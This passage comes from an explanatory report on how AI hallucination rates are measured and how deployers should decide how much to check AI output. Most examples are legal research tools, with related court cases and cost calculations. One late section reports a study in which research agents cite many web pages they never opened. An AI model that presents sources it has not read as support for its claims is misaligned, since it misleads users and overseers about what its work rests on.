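| GPT-5, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 45.8% |

The formula is close for GPT-5 and much too high for the small Llama model, whose errors were concentrated in fewer answers. It overestimates the measured rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of system and legal text, so it works best as a rough upper limit. It is still useful for correcting a serious misreading, since a deployer who sees "1.5% hallucination" and expects 98.5% of answers to be free of hallucinations would overestimate GPT-5's performance on the GDPR by almost 19 percentage points.

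The definition of an error can matter as much as the unit. Das and colleagues' broad definition includes unsupported claims, which may well be true, so they also report a strict rate that counts only contradicted claims. When GPT-5 answered GDPR questions using a search by meaning, 36.2% of its answers contained a hallucinated claim under the broad definition and 5.3% under the strict one. On the civil code, however, the strict rate for GPT-5 with keyword search is 16.6%, twice the broad rate, which would be impossible if both used the same labels. The labelling procedures probably differ, so small differences between the two rates mean little.

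### Questions, refusals and judges

The policy assistant was wrong on 30% of the questions that required combining documents, but on only 10% of questions overall. A vendor that samples employees' everyday questions would report 10%, while a researcher looking for weaknesses might ask only questions that require combining documents and report 30%. Both figures would be correct, but only the vendor's would predict how many wrong answers employees get in an ordinary month.

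An assistant's error rate also depends on whether refused questions are counted. If the assistant refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 70 wrong, its error rate is 7% of all questions or 10% of those it answered. A vendor can lower the first figure by making the assistant refuse more often, even if the answers it gives are no better.

Someone then has to decide which answers are wrong. Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another language model. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) show in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* how much the choice of model can matter. They took 916 answers that an automatic detector had flagged in a collection where people had already marked the unsupported passages, and repaired each answer in three ways: deleting the unsupported claims, replacing them with text from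 the source where possible, and having a model rewrite them.

Three models judged the same set of answers. With Qwen 2.5 as the judge, rewriting cut the share of answers with unsupported content by 28.4 percentage points. The reduction was 20.9 points with Llama 3.1 and 1.5 points with Gemma 2. A vendor that used Qwen could advertise a large improvement, while a customer who repeated the test with Gemma would see almost none.

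Gemma's scores showed so little improvement because it flagged nearly every answer, 99% before repair and 98% after rewriting. People found unsupported content in 81% of the original answers. Of the 176 answers that people marked as clean, Qwen flagged 74%, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%. These 176 were unusually hard to judge because the detector had already flagged them by mistake, and people may have missed some errors in them. The models would probably do better on a random sample. But a deployer who uses a model to score an assistant should have a person check a sample of its verdicts, including some on answers it passed.

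The judges did rank the three repairs in the same order. Deletion removed the most unsupported content and rewriting removed the least. An automatic judge can therefore be useful for comparing two versions of a system even if its percentages are far off. But deletion kept only 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. A hallucination rate doesn't count the useful sentences a system drops, so it can fall just because the system writes less.

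### The "hallucination-free" legal tools

By early 2024, companies that sell legal research tools were telling lawyers that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) had more or less solved the problem of hallucinations. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, advertised "eliminating" them. A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that none of the companies published evidence for these claims, and tested them.

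The researchers put together 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions according to the results. Eighty were general legal research questions, some of them from bar exams. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or date, for example because a court had since overturned a case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no access to documents.

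They graded every response by hand. A response was accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources for its key statements, and incomplete if it declined to answer or gave no sources. Any false or wrongly sourced response was a hallucination. Another grader independently graded 48 responses and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them, so human grading leaves some room for error. The last column of the table excludes incomplete responses.

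| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 19% | about 50% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the three tools. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less partly because they answered fewer questions. When they did answer, their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains many of its incomplete responses.

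Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI's 21% error rate would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. Length would therefore explain less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%. Magesh and colleagues also found that the Westlaw tool often retrieved relevant text and then reasoned wrongly from it.

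### How the vendors replied

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. In a reply printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the product wasn't meant for research into cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark had been about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers hadn't tested. Both objections were fair. The researchers then tested the Westlaw product, and it hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools.

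Thomson Reuters replied in June 2024 that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study used types of questions customers rarely or never ask.

This may explain part of the difference. Magesh and colleagues say that they made their questions challenging and didn't try to estimate the everyday error rate. But the tools did best on the strangest questions, those with a false premise, and they also hallucinated often on general research questions. Thomson Reuters didn't break down its results by type of question, which would have settled the matter. Even if its figure is right, an error in one answer out of ten is much more than "nearly zero".

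LexisNexis narrowed its claim in *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*, where it says that "our promise to you is not perfection" and promises only that the linked citations are free of hallucination. The narrower claim is close to true, but it covers only the links, not the answer.

Later that summer, Westlaw's head of product management proposed in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) that everyone talk about "errors" instead of "hallucinations". People often define "hallucination" narrowly as fabrication, which is only one type of error. The advice is good for buyers too, and they can ask a vendor what share of its answers contain an error.

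These percentages describe older products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), from a law and technology site, points out that the study covers neither Westlaw's CoCounsel, which it dates to August 2025, nor LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025. A deployer shouldn't quote 17% or 33% for either product, but shouldn't assume the problem has gone away either. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* mentions that a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in April 2026.

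One brief can't show how often such errors occur, and neither can a long list of them, because nobody counts the filings in which AI made no mistake. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The list could grow because errors are becoming more common, because more lawyers use AI, or because courts check more carefully. The tracker is more useful for showing what kinds of errors occur. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support, which can happen even when the link to the authority works.

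### Lawyers make errors too

A lawyer deciding whether to use a tool that is wrong one time in five needs to know how often lawyers are wrong. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared AI tools with lawyers in *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025, it put 200 US legal research questions from law firms to three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any tools they liked except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the responses without knowing who had written them.

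According to LawNext, the four AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and the lawyers scored 71%. Overall scores, which also counted citations (40%) and presentation (10%), were 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers. The AI products did better than the lawyers on three questions out of four. On these figures, a law firm that assumes AI can't be more accurate than its own researchers would have a negative calibration gap of at least 7 points.

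The lawyers were still ahead in four of the ten types of question, mainly where the questions required context, judgment or comparing several states' laws. Average scores were 14 points lower on questions about more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 of them. ChatGPT matched the legal products on accuracy but scored 6 points lower on the quality of its sources.

Several features of the study favoured the AI products. Vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, as vLex did. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. The questions came with a note on which jurisdiction to search, which removed one source of error. The lawyers tended to write short answers and lost points when these omitted something from the reference answer. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participating companies are its customers.

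An accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that exactly 20% of the answers were wrong, because graders could give partial credit. The rise from Lexis+ AI's 65% in 2024 to about 80% in 2025 isn't a measure of progress either, because the products, questions and scoring all differed. The lasting lesson from Vals AI is that an AI tool should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the work, using the same test.

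### When the right source is missing

Most questions in tests like these have an answer, but real searches sometimes miss the right document. Demir measured what newer models do when it is missing. Each question shows an excerpt from a US court opinion and several one-line descriptions of what another case decided, and the model has to pick the one that belongs in the excerpt. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from a different case and made "none of these" the correct option.

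When the right answer was missing from the options, six language models still picked a description in 38% to 86% of the questions. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 88% on the original version, in which one option was always right. A deployer who tested it only on that version would expect it to be wrong 12% of the time, but it was wrong 38% of the time when the right answer was missing.

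The test didn't use retrieval, and a multiple-choice format may make a model more likely to pick an answer. Most of the models were small or cheap, and those that could reason used a low reasoning setting. The measured rates may therefore be too high for the best current assistants.

A more cautious model can also reject more right answers. Demir tested another kind of model, called Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It wrongly picked a description in only 30% of the unanswerable questions, but it also rejected the right description in 26% of the answerable ones, compared with less than 8% for the six language models. Suppose a search misses the right case for 10 questions out of 100. Jev would cite a wrong case for about 3 of those and Gemini for about 4, but Jev would reject the right case for about 24 of the other 90 questions and Gemini for at most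 7. A firm might accept this for court filings, but probably not for questions about train fares.

### Links that don't work

Readers can't use a citation's link to check it if the link is dead. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that between 5% and 18% of the links in answers from ten models and agents didn't work. The researchers looked for an old copy of each missing page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They found no copy for 3% to 13% of all links and concluded that these pages had probably never existed. Some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

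Google's deep research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates. It gave an average of 113 links per report, of which 18.5%, or about 21, were dead. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links, of which about four failed, and most of those had once been real pages. A long list of references therefore doesn't indicate that the individual references are reliable.

In a second test, with 168,021 links, the failure rates were 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate varied by subject, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. When the researchers gave the three models a small program for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because websites block automated visitors, but most of these links opened in a real browser. All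 three models now have successors, but this remedy doesn't depend on the model's age.

A deployer can thus easily make "the links work" a nearly true belief, provided the model is competent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that had already failed.

### From one document to a whole report

It is harder to establish whether the linked page supports the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined this in AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source deep research systems on a common benchmark in May 2026. In each system, some agents search the web and summarise or copy out what they find, others turn this into notes, and an agent called the orchestrator assembles the final report.

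Hirsch and colleagues ran 20 research requests. For each request, they sampled up to ten sentences or extracts per agent and compared them with the input that agent had received. They counted as mistakes any statements the input didn't fully support and any missing or incomplete citations. They also measured the final report's citation recall, the share of claims needing support that their cited sources do support.

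| System | Mistakes when handling one document | Mistakes in all other steps | Citation recall of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 3.8% | 22.0% to 70.8% | 58.7% |
| MS-Agent | 0.9% to 6.4% | 16.8% to 61.6% | 28.5% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% | 50.0% to 92.5% | 7.1% |

AI-Q gives the clearest comparison. When its search agent copied out passages from a single page, 3.8% were faulty, mostly because the agent left out context they needed. When the same agent summarised all the pages found for a query, the rate was 62.0%. The belief that the system "summarises documents accurately" can therefore be nearly right when the agent works from one document but badly wrong when it works from several.

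Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that have it, and it is easy to mistake for a measure of truth. In AI-Q's reports, 41% of these claims lacked support, but only about 31% of the errors that the researchers traced were hallucinations, meaning statements that went beyond what the agent had read. The rest were citation mistakes. If the traced errors are typical, AI-Q hallucinated about 13% of its claims (0.41 × 0.31). For MS-Agent, 72% of claims lacked support and about 11% of the traced errors were hallucinations, which gives about 8%. So MS-Agent may have hallucinated a smaller share of its claims than AI-Q, although its citation recall was only about half as high. One of its faults was citing its own working notes by number instead of the web pages behind them.

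The same calculation gives about 88% for TrajectoryKit, which often attached an invented statistic to a real source. It ran on a small open model, and Hirsch and colleagues suspect that these differences come more from the models than from how the agents divide the work, but they didn't test this by running the same system with different models. Their judge was a model too, and it gave the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences.

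The figures also vary with the sample. AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7% on these 20 requests and 64.5% on a larger set of 50. Adding a one-sentence instruction not to use information without citations raised recall on the larger set to 69.6%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so part of that gain could be chance.

### Medicine and news

Two studies from 2025 examined similar questions about products that the public uses. In one, SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues used 800 medical questions to test automatically whether the sources that seven models cited supported their statements. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. The errors were probably concentrated in some of the answers, because if unsupported statements were spread randomly, even an answer with only three statements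 would have a 66% chance of containing one.

In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), public broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news, and journalists assessed some 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but that figure combines several kinds of fault. Serious problems with sources affected 31% of the answers, and major problems with accuracy affected 20%. The 20% figure is the better measure of how often the assistants got the news wrong.

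Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of its sourcing. An average across the four assistants would therefore mislead a deployer who had chosen one of them. The broadcasters who judged the answers compete with these assistants for an audience, so they may have been strict, though they also know the stories better than most readers.

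### The beliefs next to the figures

None of these systems answered questions about a company's leave policy. A deployer can use the published figures as a first estimate until the company runs its own test. The most useful figures for the policy assistant are those reported separately for answers drawn from a single document and answers that combine sources. The second column shows the error rate each belief would imply if taken literally.

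| Belief | Error rate it implies | Measured rate | System and date | Where the belief is nearly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from trusted sources ends hallucination | 0% of answers | 17% to 33% | Three legal tools, 2024; Magesh and colleagues | Lexis+ AI's links did lead to real documents |
| If 1.5% of claims are wrong, so are 1.5% of answers | 1.5% of answers | 20.1% | GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR, 2026; Das and colleagues | Answers that make a single claim |
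| Every link leads to a page | 0% of links | 4.2% to 18.5% | Models and agents from three companies, 2026; Rao and colleagues | Under 1% confirmed dead when capable models test their links |
| It summarises or quotes one document accurately | Close to 0% | 0.9% to 14.9% | Three deep research systems, 2026; Hirsch and colleagues | The best of the three systems |
| A report's citations support its claims | 0% of claims | 41% to 93% | The same three systems | None of the three |
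| It will say so if the right source is missing | 0% of such questions | 38% to 86% | Six language models, multiple choice, October 2026; Demir | None of the six |
| AI is less accurate than a lawyer | Accuracy below the lawyers' 71% | Accuracy of 78% to 81% | Four AI products, July 2025; Vals AI | Questions that need judgment or compare several states' laws |

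## Deciding how much to check

Checking an answer takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough damage. Suppose checking one of the policy assistant's answers takes €5 of an employee's time, a wrong answer that somebody acts on costs the company €200, and the check catches 80% of wrong answers. The check pays for itself when:

error rate × detection rate × cost of an error > cost of the check

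With these figures, the break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or about 3%.

A deployer who believes that 1% of answers are wrong expects each €5 check to save €1.60, so it doesn't check. If the true rate is 17%, the lowest that Magesh and colleagues measured for legal research tools, each check would save €27.20. Without checks, the 17 errors in 100 answers cost €3,400. With checks, the deployer would pay €500 for the checking and €680 for the errors that get through, so its mistaken belief costs it €2,220 per 100 answers.

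A mistaken belief about the error rate leads to the wrong decision only when the belief and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If the break-even point is 3%, a deployer who thinks the rate is 50% when it is 17% still makes the right decision, because both figures are above 3%.

Assuming the same error rate for all questions can also waste checks. The policy assistant is wrong on 2% of single-document lookups and 30% of questions that combine documents, or 10% overall. A deployer who knows only the overall rate will have all 700 answers checked, for a net saving of €7,700. Checking only the 200 answers to questions that combine documents would raise the net saving to €8,600, because checking a lookup costs €5 and saves €3.20 on average.

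The other numbers in the calculation are beliefs too. If an error about train fares costs €20, the break-even error rate is 31%. If an error about parental leave costs €2,000, the break-even rate is 0.3%, so a deployer should have those answers checked even if only 1% are wrong. If a reader catches 20% of errors instead of 80%, checking still pays at an error rate of 17%, but about four in five errors get through, so the deployer needs a better check.

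An estimate of the effort a check takes should include fixing any errors it finds, as it does in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a mathematical model of how people come to rely on AI. Sometimes checking and fixing take more effort than the tool saves. One participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users, stopped using language models to find research papers because sifting out the invented ones took as long as finding real ones.

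Beliefs about retrieval can end up in written rules. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) tells students to verify every reference a model generates, but to check only a 25% sample when a tool such as Elicit extracts information from papers it has retrieved. The reason given is that such tools make far fewer errors. That is generally true, but Hirsch and colleagues measured mistake rates from 0.9% to 14.9% when agents handled a single document, a range that includes the break-even rate of 3%.

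Checking a sample is still a good way to estimate the error rate. If 17 of 100 extracted facts are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, checking 25 facts has about a 97% chance of finding at least one error. The student should then check the rest.

### What lawyers told the courts

The calculation shows how beliefs should affect checking, but people may not decide this way. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from lawyers who had to explain to a judge why they cited cases that don't exist.

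In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and the airline argued that the claim came too late under an international treaty. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed cases saying that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and its research service had limited access to federal cases. According to the judge's ruling, Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it for an argument and then for cases supporting that argument. ChatGPT invented the cases, and Schwartz cited them without having the full text of any.

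His belief also affected how he interpreted the warning signs. Schwartz looked up one of the cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. The airline's lawyers then reported that they couldn't find most of the cases either. Schwartz testified that he thought ChatGPT must be finding the case somewhere, and that it might be unpublished or hard to access. Someone who knew that a language model can invent a case would have taken the same failed search as a sign that this one was invented.

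Castel accepted only part of this account. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it said yes. His first statement suggested that this had reassured him, but in his second he said he asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel called one of Schwartz's claims "highly dubious" and found that he had acted in bad faith. The search-engine belief therefore explains the original brief better than it explains the affidavit Schwartz prepared almost eight weeks later, which presented ChatGPT's excerpts as real decisions. Castel ordered Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm to pay $5,000 jointly.

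LoDuca had signed the brief because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court. He read it for style but didn't look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Understanding how ChatGPT works might not have led him to check them, since he never asked how Schwartz had done the research.

The errors are harder to spot in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing his client's sentence, which was longer because the client had led others in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which drafted the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

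The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations didn't appear in them. It also misstated two of the appeals court's earlier decisions. It said the court had reversed a longer sentence of this kind in one case, when the court had upheld it. In the other, the court had ruled for the defendant, but on how to count participants, which had nothing to do with Howe's case.

Howe admitted that he hadn't properly checked the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

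Howe said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, and the ruling doesn't record what else he believed about it. He may have assumed that a legal publisher's tool would quote cases accurately. The American Bar Association's magazine, ABA Journal, reports that a speaker at the association's technology conference gave advice along these lines, recommending paid tools that retrieve from limited datasets as a way to avoid hallucinations. But we can't tell from the case whether Howe skipped the check for this reason or another.

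404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects more explanations from court records. Some lawyers said they hadn't known that AI tools could invent cases. One in Louisiana thought she had verified her citations in an ordinary legal database, but she had used an AI-assisted one. Others mentioned a three-day deadline, illness or the death of a spouse. Most often, the lawyers blamed an assistant. A lawyer in South Carolina blamed both haste and a "naïve understanding of the technology".

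These accounts make it plausible that false beliefs lead people to skip checks, but they can't show how often this happens. A lawyer facing a penalty has a reason to claim ignorance, since it sounds better than admitting they didn't bother to check. The records also leave out lawyers who held the same beliefs but checked anyway.

A correct belief about the tool was not always enough to make people check its output, and sometimes a different belief mattered more. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited an invented case, learned of the mistake, promised not to repeat it, and then did it again. ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings* reports that a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added ChatGPT's citations to a draft without verifying them, to support a legal position he thought was well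 established. The citations were invented, though he may have been right about the law.

### Who checks, and which answers

In *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne observed people checking answers instead of asking them to explain their checking afterwards. In their experiment, 199 people answered six factual multiple-choice questions. Each page showed a chatbot's answer, which was wrong about half the time, and a button for searching the web. A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened.

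Most people either always checked or never did. Not counting AI tools, 82 participants opened at least one web page for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Neither the chatbot's correctness nor its tone, warm or neutral, made a measurable difference. But the odds of opening a web page were about 15 times lower for a person whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher.

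Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the person. This is evidence against the idea that people weigh up each answer, but beliefs may still matter because trust partly depends on them. Participants were also more likely to open a web page when they believed a specific question was hard for the chatbot, though that effect was much smaller, with odds about 1.5 times higher per standard deviation.

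The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's tone and which of its answers were correct, so the experiment is good evidence that neither had much effect on checking in this setting. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the researchers measured trust after the task, although they describe it as something participants brought with them. Participants who checked an answer, found it was wrong and then reported less trust would produce the same pattern.

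Participants who said they knew more about AI didn't check more often, but they were more likely to choose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Opening more web pages didn't predict more right answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. For example, dolphins recognised themselves in a mirror in a 2001 study, but many web pages say elephants did so first, in a better-known 2006 study. A company that counts how often its staff check may therefore overestimate how many errors they catch.

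*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 38% said they always verified its output, 51% selectively and 11% never. They tended to check answers for work or university, but not simple facts or answers to questions that didn't matter much to them.

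One participant described a rule much like the break-even calculation. They were more likely to check when an error would have a greater impact, when they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first two are good reasons to check, but the third is less reliable because it misses plausible errors, such as 12 weeks of parental leave.

Some survey participants said they didn't check because of what they believed about ChatGPT. One thought it was "reputable", and another trusted that its information came from valid Google sources. But only 3% of participants gave any reason for not checking, and the survey asked everyone just once, so it can't show whether changing people's beliefs would change what they check.

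People may also check less than they say. Some participants claimed to verify everything but also said they relied on ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

Few researchers have studied both whether people doubt an AI's answer and whether they then check it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers. Two examined skepticism and six examined verification, but none examined both. All 18 examined reliance, so researchers often infer skepticism and verification from whether people followed the AI's advice. The best evidence that beliefs cause checking would come from experiments that change a belief and record what people then check. Blanchard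 and colleagues cite one that comes close, in which descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors.

### Time, workload and incentives

People can also skip a check because they lack the time. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects claims in an answer to evidence in research papers. Participants had around twenty minutes for their tasks, and more than half mentioned lack of time as an obstacle. One said they had relied on the AI more and checked less because time was short. These are participants' own explanations, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who had more time would be. They are still a reason for caution when reading usage logs, because someone who quickly accepts a plausible answer may be managing their time or lack motivation, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language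 Models* (2026) points out.

Workload may also help explain which law firms get into trouble over AI errors in court filings. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were lawyers working alone. Pfefferkorn cites heavy caseloads and limited support, but also notes that many of the lawyers hadn't understood that AI tools can be wrong. The data can't separate these causes. Small firms also make up much of the profession, and the analysis doesn't compare their share of these cases with their share of all court filings.

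Incentives can make people skip checks even when their beliefs are correct. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a mathematical model to compare accepting an AI's answer with working it out oneself. In this model, a person gains by accepting the AI's answer when:

(own accuracy − AI's accuracy) × (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one) < effort of working it out

Suppose an employee working alone would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. The employee gains 10 points for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 3 for the effort of doing the work. The extra accuracy is worth only 0.1 × 20 = 2 points on average, less than the 3 lost to effort, so the employee does better by accepting the AI's answer, even though they know it is less likely to be right.

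The same thing can happen with the policy assistant. A wrong answer costs the company €200, but perhaps only €20 falls on the help desk employee who passes it on, as an awkward conversation. If the check takes effort worth €5 to the employee, their personal break-even error rate is 31%. They will skip the check at an error rate of 17%, and telling them the true rate won't change that. The company could give them time for checking and count it as part of the job.

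A deployer could make checking easier. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who checked answers against a full PDF took longer and reported a higher workload than people who saw retrieved passages or had help from a language model. But the people who had help from a model also trusted and relied on the AI's answers more.

### What each check catches

Even a deployer with the right error rate can choose the wrong check. "Somebody checked the citations" may mean only that the links opened.

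| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens or the cited case exists | Invented cases and web addresses | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| The quotation matches the source | Invented or altered quotations | Quotations out of context, and errors in the assistant's own words |
| The source supports the claim | Misstated rules and court decisions | Sources that are out of date, and exceptions stated elsewhere |
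| The source is still valid | Old policies and overruled cases | Misreadings of a current source |
| Nothing important is missing | A relevant rule the assistant didn't find or mention | Rules that the person checking doesn't find either |
| A second model reviews the answer | Errors that only the first model makes | Errors that both models make |
| An independent expert answers from the sources | Most of the errors above, and faulty reasoning | Errors the expert has no time to look for, or in a source the expert also trusts |

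The two court cases show that the first three checks catch different errors. In *Mata*, looking up the cases was enough to reveal a problem. In *Farris*, every authority existed, so the first check would have found nothing. The second would have caught the three false quotations, but only the third would have revealed that the court in one cited case had upheld the longer sentence.

A source can support a claim but no longer be valid. LLRX retells an example from Magesh and colleagues in which Lexis+ AI described a legal rule as current and cited the case that had overruled it. For the policy assistant, the equivalent is checking the leave policy's date and whether a newer version exists.

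Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because the answer contains nothing to look up. If an employee asks about the year-end bonus and the assistant finds only the bonus policy, its citation will be correct. Someone has to search the files separately to discover that it missed a rule on unpaid leave that also affects the bonus. Before reading the answer, it helps to list the rules that might apply.

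Software can do the first two checks cheaply, and a deployer should use it, but this barely reduces the need for someone to read the source. Suppose 17% of answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs €200. An automatic link check that catches 5% of the errors lowers the expected loss from €34 to €32.30 per answer. If reading the source costs €5 and catches 80% of the remaining errors, it lowers the expected loss by almost €26 more. A deployer who thinks working links prove that the answers are correct would skip that reading.

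A working link isn't evidence that an AI agent opened the page. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), agents using two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, opened 9% to 30% of the links they cited, depending on the model and the set of questions. Agents using Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened at most 3.5%. The agents may have read parts of the other pages in their search results, but the researchers couldn't check because the results were encrypted. Deployers still shouldn't assume that an agent has fully read every page it cites.

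A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes. If each of two reviewing models catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But two models that both receive the old handbook will probably make the same mistake and give parental leave as 12 weeks. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right. But they did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so their higher scores may be due more to differences between people than to the value of a second AI opinion.

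An expert should work out an answer from the sources before seeing the assistant's, because seeing the assistant's answer first can influence how they read the sources. This is expensive, so it makes sense mainly when errors are costly. Suppose an expert charges €50 per answer and catches 95% of errors. On questions with a 30% error rate, where an error costs €200, hiring the expert saves a net €7 per answer, compared with €43 for the ordinary €5 check. If an error costs €2,000, the expert saves a net €520 and the ordinary check €475.

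### How checking breaks down

A well-planned check may never take place, often because the responsible person leaves it to somebody who doesn't know what to look for. The Sixth Circuit criticised Howe for relying on "staff" to supervise the AI's work instead of doing it himself or asking another lawyer. The Indiana lawyer with the three-day deadline had a paralegal write the brief and didn't have time to review it carefully. A Texas lawyer read a brief that a law clerk had written with AI, but didn't examine the cases it cited.

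According to 404 Media, the Texas lawyer then banned his staff from using AI and required a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage highlighted. The printout is probably the better safeguard, because it works even if someone ignores the ban, and nobody can highlight a passage in a case that doesn't exist. The policy assistant's deployer could likewise ask staff to quote the sentence that supports an answer in their reply. An instruction like "Please check this" is too vague. LoDuca checked the brief in *Mata*, but only for style and grammar.

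People also don't open the links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, participants rarely clicked on references, even though their task was to evaluate the accuracy of each answer. Nobody told them to use the references, and some questions were about general knowledge, such as why leaves change colour, so they may already have known the answers. There were also only 12 participants, all students. Still, a company that adds links to its assistant should measure whether staff use them rather than assume they will.

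People can also become less attentive when a tool is usually right. One of the lawyers in 404 Media's collection had used Lexis's AI tool since the previous summer without a problem and would have highly recommended it. The lawyer ignored the tool's warning, didn't double-check the citations and filed a brief citing a case that doesn't exist.

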